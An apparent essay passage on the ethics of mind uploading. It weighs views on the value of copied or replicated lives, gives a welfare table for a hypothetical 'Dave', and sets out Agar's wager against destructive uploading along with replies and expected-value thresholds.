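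In *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, Broome argues that policy shouldn't ignore effects on how many people there will be. It is difficult to stay neutral about numbers while accepting Q. If making the poor copy and making the good copy are each exactly as good as making none, then the two copies are equally good, which contradicts Q. A defender of neutrality can reply that making a copy is neither better nor worse than making none, nor exactly as good, much as a career in law may be neither better nor worse than one in music. The reply is consistent, but it means that 600 units of happiness can't outweigh even a small loss elsewhere. If BioDave lost a single unit to disappointment, the scan would seem to make things worse, which is harder to believe than the claim that DigiDave's life is worth something.

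### The same life many times

On the total view, if one DigiDave is good, a thousand are a thousand times as good. Kent doubts this and offers a thought experiment that isolates the issue.

Suppose Alice, Bob and a number of others are 21 and about to die of a disease that has not damaged their brains. There is just enough time to scan them, after which we can run *N* different people's lives on computers, or run Alice's life *N* times. The computers are sealed off from the world and from each other, so no one outside gains anything and no Alice learns about the others. Everything is deterministic, and any random events a life needs come from the same list in each run, so every Alice has exactly the same experiences. All the lives are equally good, and Kent can find no reason to care whether they run side by side or one after another.

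If each life has value *V*, running Alice *N* times and running *N* different people once each are both worth *NV*. Running Alice *N* times would probably cost less, because it needs only one scan, so it seems we should choose that. Kent describes two intuitions against it. Replication futility is the claim that running Alice's life again adds no value after the first run. Replication inferiority is the weaker claim that *N* runs of Alice are worth less than one run each of *N* different people.

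Someone might accept futility because they believe the repeated runs aren't separate lives. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, perhaps it makes no difference how many times the processing happens. Kent notes that even counting the runs is hard, since we could divide every wire in a computer down the middle and call the result two computers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* would instead count Alices on separate computers as separate instances. But Kent thinks one can also accept that each Alice has experiences of her own and still hold that repeating them is worthless.

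This view is less attractive if Alice's life is agony. If a second run of a good life adds nothing good, a second run of a terrible one should add nothing bad, and a company that had tortured one Alice could run her again without doing any more harm. Few people would accept that if they believed the second Alice felt the pain as much as the first.

Inferiority is easier to accept. Kent finds it hard to escape the thought that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He can't explain this by saying that people tire of repetition, because nobody in the experiment experiences the repetition. He would be grateful for an extra year of life in a computer, but hardly more grateful to hear that the same year would run several times. Fairness may matter too, since Alice gets *N* lives while Bob gets none. Suppose the clinic had only one computer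 and could copy either Dave, who has 40 years ahead of him, or the dying Alice. If her digital life would be as good as DigiDave's, the total is 640 either way, but it seems fairer to choose Alice. If uploading would save her, the person-affecting view also gives a reason to choose her, because she needs the computer and Dave doesn't.

Kent suggests that Parfit leaned towards futility, because Parfit considered that two successors would together live twice as long and still concluded that dividing was about as good as ordinary survival. This is weak evidence, because Parfit's successors would lead different lives and he was asking what division was worth to the person who divided.

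Kent's argument about near-identical lives is the most important step for DigiDave. If a spot in Alice's vision is briefly a slightly different shade of red in one run, with no further effects, her life is worth almost exactly what it would have been without the change. It would be odd if this change turned a worthless repetition into a second life of full value, so whatever we say about identical lives must also be nearly true of almost identical ones. Kent would like a measure of how different two lives are, and a rule for how their joint value depends on that difference, but he has neither. He thinks it reasonable, and perhaps wise, to treat any two people now alive as different enough to count in full, because doing otherwise might help someone dehumanise a group they dislike.

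We can apply this to a DigiDave who never outgrows anybody. Suppose he runs at human speed in a perfect simulation of BioDave's town, and has BioDave's next 40 years exactly as BioDave has them, at 1 unit a year. If *s* is the share of a repeated life's value that counts, the two lives together are worth

40 + 40*s*.

Ordinary addition makes *s* equal to 1, for a total of 80. With futility *s* is 0 and the total is 40, as if nobody had scanned Dave. With inferiority *s* is between 0 and 1. If the simulation then diverges from the town, and DigiDave makes different friends and takes up different work, *s* should rise towards 1. This seems to imply that growing apart from the original may be what gives a copy's life its separate value, though that is an inference from Kent's argument, not a claim he makes.

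If Dave cares about psychological connectedness, he has the greatest stake in a copy who stays psychologically close to him. But if the inference is right, the world gains least from that copy while BioDave is alive. This conflict disappears if the scan destroys Dave's brain, because DigiDave then isn't repeating anyone else's life.

The inference doesn't require DigiDave to become better than BioDave, or even very different. If he moved to another virtual town and repaired boats there, he would be about as distinct from BioDave as many identical twins are from each other, and each twin's life counts in full. In our case, he spends his first morning in a new world and lives ten days for every one of BioDave's. His life hardly repeats BioDave's, so his 600 units count in full.

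### The verdicts side by side

The table gives the value of each choice, counting only what happens after the day of the scan.

| What counts | No copying | Non-destructive scan | Destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| For Dave, if only the biological life counts | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| For Dave, if both branches count in full | 40 | 640 | 600 |
| For Dave, if his stake halves every 50 years | about 31 | about 139 | about 108 |
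| For the world, on the total view | 40 | 640 | 600 |

The second and fourth rows have the same numbers but measure different things. In the second row, 640 is the welfare Dave has to look forward to on the morning of the scan. In the fourth, it is the welfare the world will contain. Suppose a technician loads the wrong file, and the computer runs a stranger called Carla who is just as happy for just as long. In the second row, the figure for a non-destructive scan falls from 640 to 40 and the figure for a destructive one falls from 600 to 0, while the fourth row stays the same.

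The rows also differ in who has reason to want DigiDave to exist. If the second is right, Dave has a selfish reason to pay for the scan, and a passer-by has no more reason to care about Dave's good fortune than about anyone else's. If the fourth is right, the passer-by has as much reason as Dave to want DigiDave to exist. Consent doesn't affect the fourth row either. If Dave refused a destructive scan and the clinic performed it anyway, the total would still be 600 instead of 40. Most people who find the total view attractive will want to add a rule that forbids killing people to increase the total.

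If DigiDave is a new person, the first row can also represent the person-affecting view, because only Dave's life can then go better or worse than it otherwise would have.

### Agar's wager

Dave doesn't know which row is right. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that this kind of ignorance is enough to make destructive uploading irrational. Agar's doubt is about consciousness. Kurzweil expects computers to think, but John Searle argues that a computer only shuffles symbols, like a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of them. Uploading gives you much greater powers if Kurzweil is right but kills you if Searle is, while refusing keeps you alive in either case.

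Agar models the bet on Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The stakes in uploading are finite, so the probabilities matter. Agar thinks that even someone who is 80% sure of Kurzweil's view should refuse to upload. One reason is that the people who face this choice will probably have a lot to lose. He expects that before anyone can upload a mind, medicine will reach what Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, when new treatments add years to our lives faster than we use them up. Another reason is that the extra benefits of uploading may not mean much to the person choosing. Most of us would take a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars over a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the average winnings are the same. Agar also suspects that parents would find the prospect of no longer caring about their children as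 horrifying as that of being unable to protect them.

Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that a principle against doing anything that might kill you can't guide action, because it forbids too much. A summary of his reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) says it would rule out crossing the road and even the brain implants that Agar himself accepts. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes, and he accuses Agar of switching points of view. According to IEET, Agar measures the losses from the standpoint of future people who already have very long lives, but measures the gains from ours. An extra million dollars changes most people's lives but does little for a multimillionaire, who might still be tempted by a much larger prize. Someone who already had centuries to live might likewise be tempted by uploading.

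Agar answered in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he conceded that a risk of death makes uploading irrational only if it is reasonably large, but argued that the risk from uploading is large enough. His reason was that intelligent people disagree about the same arguments, so nobody should be too confident. For example, he is fairly sure that the world is entirely physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it.

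That is a good reason not to set the risk at zero, but it doesn't tell us how high a risk is too high. Dave's figures allow us to work it out for him. We have assumed that DigiDave is conscious, so Searle's doubt doesn't arise, but Dave can still doubt whether DigiDave's life will count as his own. Call the probability that it does *p*. If Dave wants the highest expected value, he should choose the destructive scan over staying human when

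600*p* > 40,

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/15, or about 7%. If his stake in both futures halves every 50 years, he compares about 108*p* with about 31, and *p* has to be above about 28%. If medicine offered BioDave 400 years at 1 unit, with no fading, *p* would have to be above 2/3. Fading wouldn't change this last figure, because it would shrink two lives of equal length by the same proportion.

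Agar is right that better medicine makes uploading a much worse bet. But at his own figure of 80%, uploading would be worth 480 units to Dave, against 400 for staying human. Expected value alone doesn't support the wager here, so it needs some further reason for caution.

### What expected value leaves out

Agar's lottery provides one. Suppose each further century means less to Dave than the one before, and he values a life at the square root of its units. Then 400 units count as 20 and 600 as about 24.5, so he should upload only if *p* is above about 82%, and someone who was 80% sure should refuse. With only 40 units to lose, Dave should upload if *p* is above about 26%. The wager is therefore strong for people with centuries ahead of them and weak for people who are about to die, as Agar accepts.

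A single *p* also combines separate doubts. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that it can be rational to believe we would survive gradual replacement but not a scan and copy. Dave might then put *p* at 70% for gradual replacement and 20% for a scan and copy. If we stop assuming that DigiDave is conscious, *p* has to include that doubt too. If there is an 80% chance that DigiDave is conscious and a 50% chance that his life would then count as Dave's, *p* is only 40%. Someone who cares only about the total can ignore the doubt about whose life it is, but not the doubt about consciousness.

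How much Dave would gain from uploading may also depend on the theory on which he survives it. As Weir argues, the view on which uploading is easiest to survive is also one on which survival matters less. Suppose Dave thinks there are two possibilities: either what matters is psychological ties, which fade over time, or only his biological life counts, and it counts in full. Uploading would give him about 108 units on the first theory and nothing on the second, while staying human would give him 31 and 40. The first theory would then need a probability of about 34%, instead of 28%, for uploading to be the better choice. This calculation assumes that a unit means the same on both theories, which is far from obvious.

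DigiDave's life might also go badly. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky warns that whoever controls a virtual environment could have frightening control over the people in it. If there is a 10% chance that DigiDave will have −600 units instead of 600, his expected welfare falls to 480, and *p* has to be above 1/12 instead of 1/15. Dave may fear four centuries of captivity much more than death, even though the risk seems to raise the threshold only slightly.

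This risk also differs from that of an ordinary operation. If surgeons tell a thousand patients that they have a 70% chance of surviving, about 700 of them will probably live. If a thousand people upload because they are 70% sure that uploading preserves what matters, either it works for all of them or they have all died for nothing, depending on whether the theory is true. This needn't change what Dave should do for his own sake, but it is a strong reason for a society not to upload everyone at once.

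Dave could avoid the bet by choosing the non-destructive scan. In every row of the table, it is worth at least as much as any other choice, apart from the few units BioDave might lose to envy and disappointment. The closest-continuer theory, which isn't in the table, favours the destructive scan, but few people would trust the theory enough to have their brains destroyed.

Agar opposes the non-destructive scan too, for a different reason. He thinks uploads who kept getting more intelligent would soon be far more powerful than humans, and he sees little chance that the two could go on living together as equal citizens. James Hughes, a more optimistic transhumanist, thinks a democracy could require equal treatment for everyone, however unequal their powers. Agar grants that this might work while the gap was moderate and steady, but not if it kept growing. One DigiDave is unlikely to threaten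 anybody, but a clinic that sold the same scan to millions of people would have to take Agar's worry seriously, and the table doesn't cover that worry.
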